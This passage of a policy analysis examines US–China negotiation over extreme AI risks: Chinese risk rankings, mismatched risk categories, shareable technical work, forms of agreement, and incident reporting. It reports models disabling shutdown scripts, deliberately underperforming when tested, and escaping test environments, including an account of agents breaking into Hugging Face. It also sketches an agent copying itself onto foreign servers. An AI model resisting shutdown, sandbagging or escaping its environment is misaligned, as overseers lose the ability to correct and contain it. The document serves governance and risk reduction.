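The clearest Chinese ranking comes from a November 2025 report by CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control "medium-low priority" because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher.

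A severe but unlikely risk can reasonably rank below a milder but likely one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing control of an advanced system would do 10,000 units of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening this year, while a data leak would do 20 units and has a 90% chance. The expected harm is 10 units for losing control and 18 for the leak. If the chance of losing control rises to 0.5%, its expected harm rises to 50. A ranking like CAICT's can therefore change quickly when new evidence appears, and CAICT wrote its report eight months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

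CAICT had more evidence about hacking. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, rating two as high risk and nine as medium. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The report did not discuss biological weapons, although CAICT's president had previously stressed their importance.

China's arms control white paper, published three days later, had a similar gap. It warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but didn't mention AI in its passages on biological and cyber threats. AI Safety in China suggests the government may simply have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on chemicals it had helped host. Omissions like these are weak evidence of what Beijing cares about.

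Concern about loss of control also seems to have reached more senior levels in China. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, proposed international emergency plans that could include halting the use of a dangerous model. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions, however, did not address AI safety. By July 2026, Xi himself was calling for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, compiled the memo to show that China was willing to coordinate, so it collects encouraging statements rather than a balanced sample.

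The newest official list is the third version of China's AI safety framework. The standards committee TC260 released it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles what OpenAI disclosed in July.

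TC260 also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and asks whether its speed and direction might escape human prediction and control. But its framework calls promoting innovation the "first priority". TC260 acknowledges the danger more fully than CAICT did, without committing Beijing to slow anything down.

### The same dangers under different headings

Negotiators comparing their lists would find that the categories don't match. American companies and European regulators mostly sort extreme risks by the kind of harm or ability. TC260 sorts them by whether they arise from the technology itself (inherent risks), from how people use it (application risks), or from its wider effects on society (secondary risks).

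| Danger | Usual Western category | TC260's category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model refuses to shut down | Loss of control | Inherent risk, under models |
| An agent starts a cyberattack nobody asked for | Loss of control or cyber offence | Application risk, under cybersecurity |
| AI escapes human control | Loss of control | Secondary risk |
| A criminal uses AI to hack a bank | Cyber offence | Application risk, under cybersecurity |
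| Another country cuts off the supply of chips | Trade or security policy | Inherent risk, under computing infrastructure |

The table shows one reason why loss of control is awkward to negotiate. An American official would call it a single danger, but the Chinese framework covers it in three separate parts, and a different agency could end up responsible for each. An agreement on "agent security" might cover some cases and leave out others without either side noticing.

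The last row is more divisive. TC260 lists export controls by "individual countries" as a threat to the AI supply chain. Washington wants to discuss safety without discussing chips, but Chinese officials could argue that American chip restrictions fall under China's own definition of AI safety. Something similar happened in Geneva in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans came to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation wanted the export controls lifted.

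Language makes this worse, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". TC260's English title page translates it as "safety" when the subject is AI, but the same word is translated as "security" in the committee's name. Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable", and the new framework uses the same Chinese phrase as a guiding principle. Kimmel points out that such words can mean protecting users, or protecting Chinese technology and national security from foreigners. An American company might satisfy the first meaning by letting users switch off an agent, but it could never satisfy the second because its product would still be American.

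Even "loss of control" has a second meaning in Chinese documents. The 2025 framework warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here the phrase means dangerous information reaching the wrong people, which Western experts would call misuse. Two delegations could therefore agree to prevent "loss of control" while one meant AI systems escaping human control and the other meant terrorists getting weapons knowledge from a chatbot.

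Chinese regulation can also treat hazardous knowledge as a matter of content security, which covers what a model is allowed to tell people. TC260 describes attacks that get around a model's safeguards as a way to make it produce "illegal information", a phrase broad enough to cover both a recipe for a toxin and banned political speech. CAICT observed that foreign tests focus on extreme risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with the country's laws and values. A Chinese company could therefore truthfully report that its model had passed a safety test, even if the test contained few questions about biology.

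Negotiators could avoid some of this confusion by describing events instead of naming categories. For example, "a model disables the program meant to shut it down" leaves much less room for misunderstanding than "loss of control".

### Which technical work rivals could share

Once two governments agree on a danger, they still need to find technical work their experts can do together. Bucknall and colleagues compared four kinds: research on verification, shared protocols, shared infrastructure and joint evaluations of models. They asked whether each could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. They judged verification research and shared protocols less challenging than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations.

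Research on verification did well because it mostly involves checking existing claims. If a developer states that it trained a model on certain data, a verifier only has to confirm or reject the claim, while someone evaluating the model might have to find out what the data were. A method for confirming how much computing power a developer used is also unlikely to help anyone build a better model.

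Inspectors who test such a method in a data centre could still learn about its hardware and weaknesses, and a partner could hide a flaw in the method that would later let its own government fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. This would help with software that anyone can read, but probably less with secret features of a chip. Designing a verification tool with a rival is also much easier than letting the rival use it in one's own data centres.

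Shared protocols did well because they record what both sides already know. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, would reveal nothing about either country's models. The main danger is that governments and companies might use the process to favour their own industries, as they have sometimes done with other technical standards.

Joint evaluations are riskier because testers have to bring out a model's best performance, and the methods for doing this can also improve the model. Telling models to "think step by step" once raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Developers who want a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a test for that ability to measure their progress. Tests of hacking skills might expose sensitive information too.

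The more basic problem with shared infrastructure is that it has many uses. A cluster of chips that two countries built for safety research could also train a dangerous model, and either partner could tamper with it. But Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still cooperate on parts of these two groups, by sharing general testing software or jointly testing whether models produce false or biased content.

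Kimmel asked which subjects governments should discuss, while Bucknall and colleagues asked what experts could safely do together. Weapons led Kimmel's survey, and tests for weapons are among the most sensitive to share, but these findings don't necessarily conflict. Governments could choose to discuss biological weapons and have experts work on shared protocols, without sharing the actual tests.

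Other researchers set different limits on technical cooperation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that it may be safer to avoid such cooperation and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. That would rule out much of the verification research. IAPS's earlier *Topics for Track IIs* (2024) went further and included technical details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned AI evade oversight. Experts therefore disagree about sharing details of the tests that matter most for loss of control, even though addressing that danger seems to require such sharing.

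RAND and Bucknall et al. both mention a Cold War example, the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and a safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too. It may be harder to share methods for controlling an AI agent without also revealing the methods that make it useful.

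Bucknall and colleagues assessed the dangers of each activity and left its benefits for later research. Their ranking therefore shows which work would be least risky to share, but some of that work might do little to prevent a catastrophe. The ranking also rests on their own judgement, because rivals haven't tried most of these projects together.

### How the rankings compare with the four tests

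The four tests used throughout this comparison predict some of these results better than others.

| Danger | What the four tests suggest | What experts and documents add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological uplift | Shared harm, little military demand and some cheap remedies | It leads Kimmel's survey, but Chinese documents cover it unevenly |
| Cyber offence | Too useful to ban, though some parts are separable | Former officials favour repairing software, and Chinese lists include cybercrime |
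| Loss of control | Nobody wants it, but prevention may be costly | Xi warns about it, but it isn't among Kimmel's leading topics |
| Autonomous replication | A narrow rule might cost little | It rarely appears as a separate topic |

The match on biology and hacking is encouraging but isn't independent proof. Kimmel says the scores are high because the two governments' interests align, which is close to the tests' own criteria. Experts who reason the same way will tend to reach the same answer, and they could all be wrong about what leaders want.

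Replication is harder to rank because the lists seldom separate it from other autonomous behaviour, though the tests suggest that a rule against unauthorised copying would be fairly easy to accept. TC260's description of models that exceed their instructions includes taking system permissions and outside resources without approval. An AI would often need to do this to copy itself, but the description doesn't mention copying.

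Loss of control scores well on shared interest because that test considers only the harm. Feasibility also depends on the remedy, and a government may fear a runaway system but still refuse to delay its own AI development. Views also differ on how likely loss of control is. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate centres on whether it could threaten humanity. Someone who thinks good management will keep AI under control has little reason to accept burdensome limits.

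The United States and China are also short of people who could negotiate. In what Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap", the people who know most about testing AI often lack the power to decide anything, and the officials with power lack the skills to evaluate the most advanced models. At least nine American agencies and offices are involved, but none clearly controls testing, release decisions or talks with China. Biological weapons have had treaty delegations for half a century, so diplomats who want to discuss them know whom to contact.

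These obstacles stem partly from how officials present the subject. MacCarthy and Schonander propose limiting the talks to a short list of risks, namely hacking, weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The list does not name loss of control, but they also want experts to compare techniques for keeping models inside safe environments, which is a large part of preventing it. Officials who would never sign a statement about runaway superintelligence might let their engineers discuss how to stop an agent from leaving a test server.

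Chinese priorities may also be changing. In September 2026, AI Safety in China (2026) reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. If CAICT repeated its ranking now, it would find it harder to call loss of control unlikely in the near term. But the cost of prevention would be unchanged, as would the suspicion that the other side wants safety talks mainly to slow its rival down.

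## What form of agreement could survive when relations worsen?

An agreement on a well-chosen subject can still collapse because of a quarrel about something else. In August 2022, after Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled three series of military talks with the United States. It also suspended cooperation on subjects as distant from Taiwan as the return of illegal immigrants, according to its Foreign Ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China stopped this work to punish Washington and did not complain that any of it had gone badly.

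Six months later, China refused to talk during a crisis, when a misunderstanding could have been especially dangerous. On February 4, 2023, immediately after shooting down the Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China declined, as Ratner (2023), a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate. The Washington Times (2023) reported that a Chinese military spokesman said the American use of force had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for talks. The two countries did not agree to reopen their military talks until November 2023, according to Lawfare.

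### Why some arrangements lasted

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, survived worse quarrels. Their warships often followed each other closely, and captains sometimes risked a collision to make a point. The agreement set rules for these encounters, such as forbidding crews to simulate attacks by aiming their guns at the other side's ships.

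The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980, the US Navy protested that Soviet ships and aircraft had violated the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement six times in about a week around one American ship. After two more incidents that month, the navy's top officer considered postponing the agreement's annual review, due in Moscow in May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that a legal adviser argued against this, because a postponement might let Moscow claim that Washington had broken the agreement and demand a new one, and because the review was the place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but refused the more extravagant social events, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

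The reviews continued under Ronald Reagan. His navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, American pilots had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was a hawk who wanted a much larger navy, which makes his praise more convincing.

Communicating through naval attachés instead of diplomats helped the agreement last, according to a review of Winkler's book republished by Khabarhub. But the rules applied only on the high seas, so they were unclear in disputed waters such as those off Crimea, where Soviet ships rammed two American warships in 1988, according to Air University.

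Good rules don't fully explain why the agreement survived. China and the United States borrowed many of them for their own maritime agreement in 1998, which also provided for annual, confidential meetings, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. China cancelled those meetings, along with other talks, in 2022.

The difference was probably how much each side wanted the talks. American and Soviet ships shadowed each other around the world, so both navies had a lot to lose from a collision. Most encounters between American and Chinese forces happen near China. Beijing objects to American patrols there, and a rule that makes them safer also makes them easier to continue.

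An AI agreement is more likely to last if both governments would lose a lot if it ended. Suppose a series of talks is worth 5 units a year to Washington but only 1 to Beijing. If Beijing cancelled the talks in protest, it would lose 1 unit while Washington lost 5. If the talks were worth 5 units to each, cancelling them would hurt Beijing as much as Washington.

American help with nuclear locks lasted because it did not depend on further meetings. Once the United States had shared the basic designs in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union could keep using them even if relations worsened. The United States could not have taken the knowledge back, so this approach works only for help that a government would not regret giving, even to an enemy.

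*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) studies three American and Soviet attempts to cooperate on nuclear risks in the 1950s and 1960s. It finds that such cooperation lasts longer when neither side thinks it will give the other an advantage, leaders think about the long term, and cheating is hard to hide. It also advises officials to keep cooperation separate from other disputes and avoid negotiating in public. The evidence comes from only three cases, and cooperation may be harder on AI than on nuclear weapons, because the technology changes within months and leaders on both sides talk about winning.

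### Four forms of agreement

Rivals can choose among at least four forms of agreement, which differ in what they require and in what a quarrel could destroy.

| Form | What each government does | What a quarrel could end | Where it fits best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel national action | Reduces risks at home and compares methods | The meetings, but not the measures at home | Biological uplift |
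| Confidence-building measures | Warns its rival and explains accidents | Contact, if one side refuses it | Escaped AI agents and cyber accidents |
| Shared red lines | Promises never to do a defined thing | The will to keep the promise | Unauthorised self-copying, attacks on nuclear command systems |
| Verified limits | Accepts a limit and lets its rival check | The checks, and then the limit | Slowing the development of the most capable AI |

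#### Parallel national action

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country tests and regulates its own models because it believes its security requires this, whatever the other does. The two would still meet to compare methods. Sheehan would probably share a technique that made a model 25% safer even if it also made it 2% more capable. He thinks Americans could learn from China too, since its regulators have built a system for registering and testing models without dramatically slowing innovation.

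Sheehan does not expect either side to believe the other's promises. He argues that officials can tell from a long technical conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger and worked on safeguards. That seems right, but they would learn less about whether the other government would use those safeguards when it is in a hurry.

MacCarthy and Schonander similarly argue for exchange without negotiation. Neither country would adopt a safety test just because the other had agreed to, so neither could withdraw the test to punish the other. They see Biden and Xi's nuclear statement as a model because they believe the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it.

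This works well for biological risks. A government that screens DNA orders makes a terrorist attack less likely even if its rival screens nothing. If the two governments stopped speaking, both would still have reason to keep screening.

Parallel promises work less well when each side's restraint depends on the other's. In March 1958, the Soviet Union offered to stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. The pause began about seven months later, after many hurried tests, and held for almost three years without a treaty. McDonnell describes how doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing complicated the talks on a permanent ban. Moscow ended the pause in September 1961. An AI slowdown based on such promises could fail in the same way, and developers might also rush to train their largest models before it began.

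#### Confidence-building measures

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 as a confidence-building measure. She points out that the channel and the accompanying dialogue would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power, and that neither includes verification or enforcement. Governments that refuse to limit AI might still accept such a channel, because it could keep an accident from starting a conflict.

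An article in Lawfare suggests borrowing from two Cold War precedents, the 1963 hotline agreement and a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. In the 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A similar promise about AI would demand little of a government, though it would sometimes have to admit an embarrassing failure.

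In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings modelled partly on the US–Chinese maritime talks. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information, set procedures for warnings and review incidents. Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The cancellation of the maritime talks in 2022 suggests that mutual benefit matters most.

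Confidence-building measures are better suited to stopping an accident from causing a crisis than to managing a severe one. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommends a way for each country to signal that it has lost control of an uncrewed ship or aircraft, but warns that scenario exercises suggest such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis.

#### Shared red lines

A red line is a promise never to do a specific thing. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines like those Triolo proposes should wait until regular contact has restored some trust.

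A red line needs no inspectors or meetings, so there is little for an angry government to suspend. But it lasts only while each side has a reason to respect it. Leaders have their own reasons to keep a promise that machines won't order a nuclear strike. The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking was weaker because China gave up something useful and relied on Washington to keep its side of a wider bargain. A promise not to release AI that copies itself without permission is probably closer to the nuclear one, as long as it doesn't cover spying.

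#### Verified limits

Chris McGuire, who has worked on arms control with Russia and AI policy towards China, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that the United States and China will eventually need to negotiate an agreement with real constraints to ensure that neither uses an AI model that endangers the public. Exchanging good practices would not stop a government that knew a model was dangerous but thought it needed the model to stay ahead.

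McGuire considers such an agreement extremely unlikely at present. He finds that two countries have limited major strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal overall or when one had decided it could not win. He puts the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in the second group. Gorbachev had concluded that the Soviet Union could not afford to continue the arms race, so he accepted a treaty under which it destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. China still believes it can overtake the United States in AI, so McGuire wants Washington to convince Beijing that it can't catch up, and then negotiate.

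This strategy could take years, and someone might build a dangerous model first. It would also confirm Beijing's suspicion that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind. And a country may accept an unequal limit without giving up the competition. In the Washington naval treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, and later challenged both. That treaty had more than two members, so it falls outside McGuire's pattern, but it suggests the pattern need not always hold.

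His historical argument is strongest for limits on the most capable AI, since those limits could decide which country leads. It is weaker for a rule that keeps AI from giving terrorists recipes for viruses, because that rule would leave both countries free to compete.

Verification also doesn't protect a limit from politics. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend New START largely to the war in Ukraine and to American concern about the growing arsenal of China, which was not a party to the treaty. A US–Chinese limit on AI could lose support in the same way if a third country began to catch up.

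These four forms can build on one another. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) recommends a series of small agreements on extreme risks and crisis management, along with investment in verification tools. If relations improved, the governments could base a stricter agreement on methods they had already tested. If relations worsened, they might lose one agreement without losing the others.

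### An escaped agent, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent breaks out of the test environment and copies itself to a Chinese university's servers, which have suitable chips and poor security. Nobody told it to go there, but some of the university's labs do research for the Chinese military.

The company would first have to report the incident to its own government. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes such reporting, a formal notice to an official body after a specific event, from the informal exchange of safety information. A formal duty is better here because a company might otherwise hesitate to tell anyone, and only its government can speak officially to Beijing.

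Existing deadlines are too slow. The European Union's code of practice requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). That may be quick enough to find out what went wrong, but not to stop an agent that copies itself. In Palisade's experiment, a model spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. At that rate, it could make more than 50 further moves in two days if it kept finding suitable servers. A workable timetable might look like this:

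| Deadline | Who sends the message | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour after the company discovers the escape | The company, to a US government office | Where the agent has gone and what it can do |
| 4 hours | The US government, to the Chinese government | The addresses of affected computers, how to recognise and stop the agent, and a statement that no American agency sent it |
| 24 hours | The Chinese government, to the US government | Whether the instructions worked and where any copies went next |
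| 15 days | The US government, to the Chinese government | A timeline, the cause, the known harm and the repairs |

The messages should go between technical teams, with political leaders informed at the same time. CISA on the American side and CNCERT, China's computer emergency team, would be natural choices. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, reports that the new channel is so far little more than an open line between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. They might calm a crisis, but technical teams would have to help the university find the copies.

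All these deadlines depend on the company noticing the escape, but the victim may notice first. Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive has wondered what would have happened if it had not, according to a column in Jewish World Review. The Chinese team should therefore be able to send the Americans a description of the intruder and ask whose it is. Washington could promise to answer within a few hours, even if only to say that it was still checking.

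#### What stays secret

The Americans would not have to share the model's weights or explain how the company trained it or exactly how it escaped, because those details could help someone build a similar agent or repeat the escape. Singer would set a similar limit on routine exchanges, in which participants would compare general approaches but withhold the specific methods that testers use to make a model behave dangerously. The Chinese would not have to reveal what was on the university's servers.

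Some information is harder to handle. For example, the agent may have used a software flaw that nobody else knew about. The university needs to fix the flaw, but China's intelligence services could use the details to attack American networks. The US government could tell the university which service to disconnect. It could also report the flaw to the software's maintainers, who would then release a fix to everyone.

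The agent may also have sent some of the university's files back to the company. The company could promise to delete them, but China could not rule out that American spies had read them first. If the files were valuable enough, it might treat the accident as spying even if it believed nobody had planned it.

#### Accident or attack?

No single clue would prove that the escape was an accident, because a spy agency could use an accident as a cover story. A warning that arrived before China discovered the agent would be good evidence, since a spy would usually prefer to stay hidden. Stop instructions that worked on every copy would also be good evidence, and Chinese engineers could check them for themselves. The engineers could also examine what the agent did, since one that only searched for more computing power would be less suspicious than one that went straight to the military research.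 An accident would also seem more likely if the agent had broken into American computers along the way.

We can use invented numbers to estimate how much a warning might help. Suppose Beijing expects a prompt warning with working instructions after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks.

| Situation | Chance of an attack before considering the warning | After a prompt warning | After no warning |
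| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tension | 50% | 11% | 82% |
| Crisis over Taiwan | 90% | 53% | 98% |

In ordinary times, the warning would leave Beijing fairly confident that the escape was an accident. During a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would think an attack slightly more likely than an accident despite the warning, so a second piece of evidence, such as American help in removing the copies, would matter more.

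A government can also misread a signal that its rival thinks is reassuring. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was showing restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If American engineers disconnected their own networks to contain the agent, Chinese officers might think the Americans were preparing for a cyber war. The warning should therefore explain any unusual defensive steps.

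The two countries could practise by releasing an agreed, harmless program on isolated servers. They would find out whether messages reached the right people at night or on a public holiday, and whether translators understood the technical terms. After a real incident, they could hold a review like the naval ones. An outside investigation might also help. Two American research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a report on the Hugging Face attack, and Singer suggests American experts could use the report in discussions with China. Beijing might doubt an American report, but it could at least check the claims against its own servers.

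### Chips and distillation

American controls on chip exports are the most obvious threat to a separate safety agreement. Sheehan says Washington should walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for looser controls, because a government that adopts safety measures as a concession will not carry them out properly. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep chips out of the talks. McGuire wants tighter controls but thinks China and the United States could still cooperate on safety.

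These proposals to separate safety talks from export controls all come from Americans, and they favour the American position. The United States would keep its controls and still get the talks. In Geneva in 2024, China asked for looser controls, and it counts foreign export controls among AI's risks, so it has little reason to accept the separation.

McGuire's strategy makes the separation even harder. If chip controls are meant to help bring about an AI agreement by convincing China that it has lost, Beijing would have reason to resist both the controls and the agreement.

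China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the September dialogue took place within the trade consultations. This arrangement ties safety to trade. One advantage is that Bessent and He have authority and meet often. But if the trade talks collapsed, the people who were supposed to warn each other about AI would no longer be speaking.

A second dispute concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models to build competitors.

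Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The disagreement matters because an official who thinks China's progress depends on American models will see every technical exchange as another chance for China to copy them.

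Distillation also makes safety testing harder. Rivals can check each other's public models by asking them thousands of questions, but a company might mistake this for an attempt to copy its model and block the account. The two governments could agree on a few registered testing accounts, each with a limit on the number of questions. A tester might need several thousand answers about dangerous subjects, but copying a model's general abilities would probably take far more. Companies would still worry about unregistered accounts, as they already do.

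There is some evidence that separate talks can survive these disputes. The September dialogue went ahead less than two weeks after the distillation accusations, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. But neither government had to sacrifice anything to hold those meetings, and both presidents wanted a successful summit. A dispute over Taiwan would be a much harder test.

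Separate channels will probably work best if they don't depend on a meeting or a telephone call. Each government could promise to send warnings even while other talks were suspended, and pass laws requiring its companies to report escapes to it. Warnings should be in writing because a call needs someone to accept it, and China refused the Pentagon's call in 2023. A written warning could reach the Chinese technical team without anyone agreeing to talk, and the team could start removing the agent from the university's servers.
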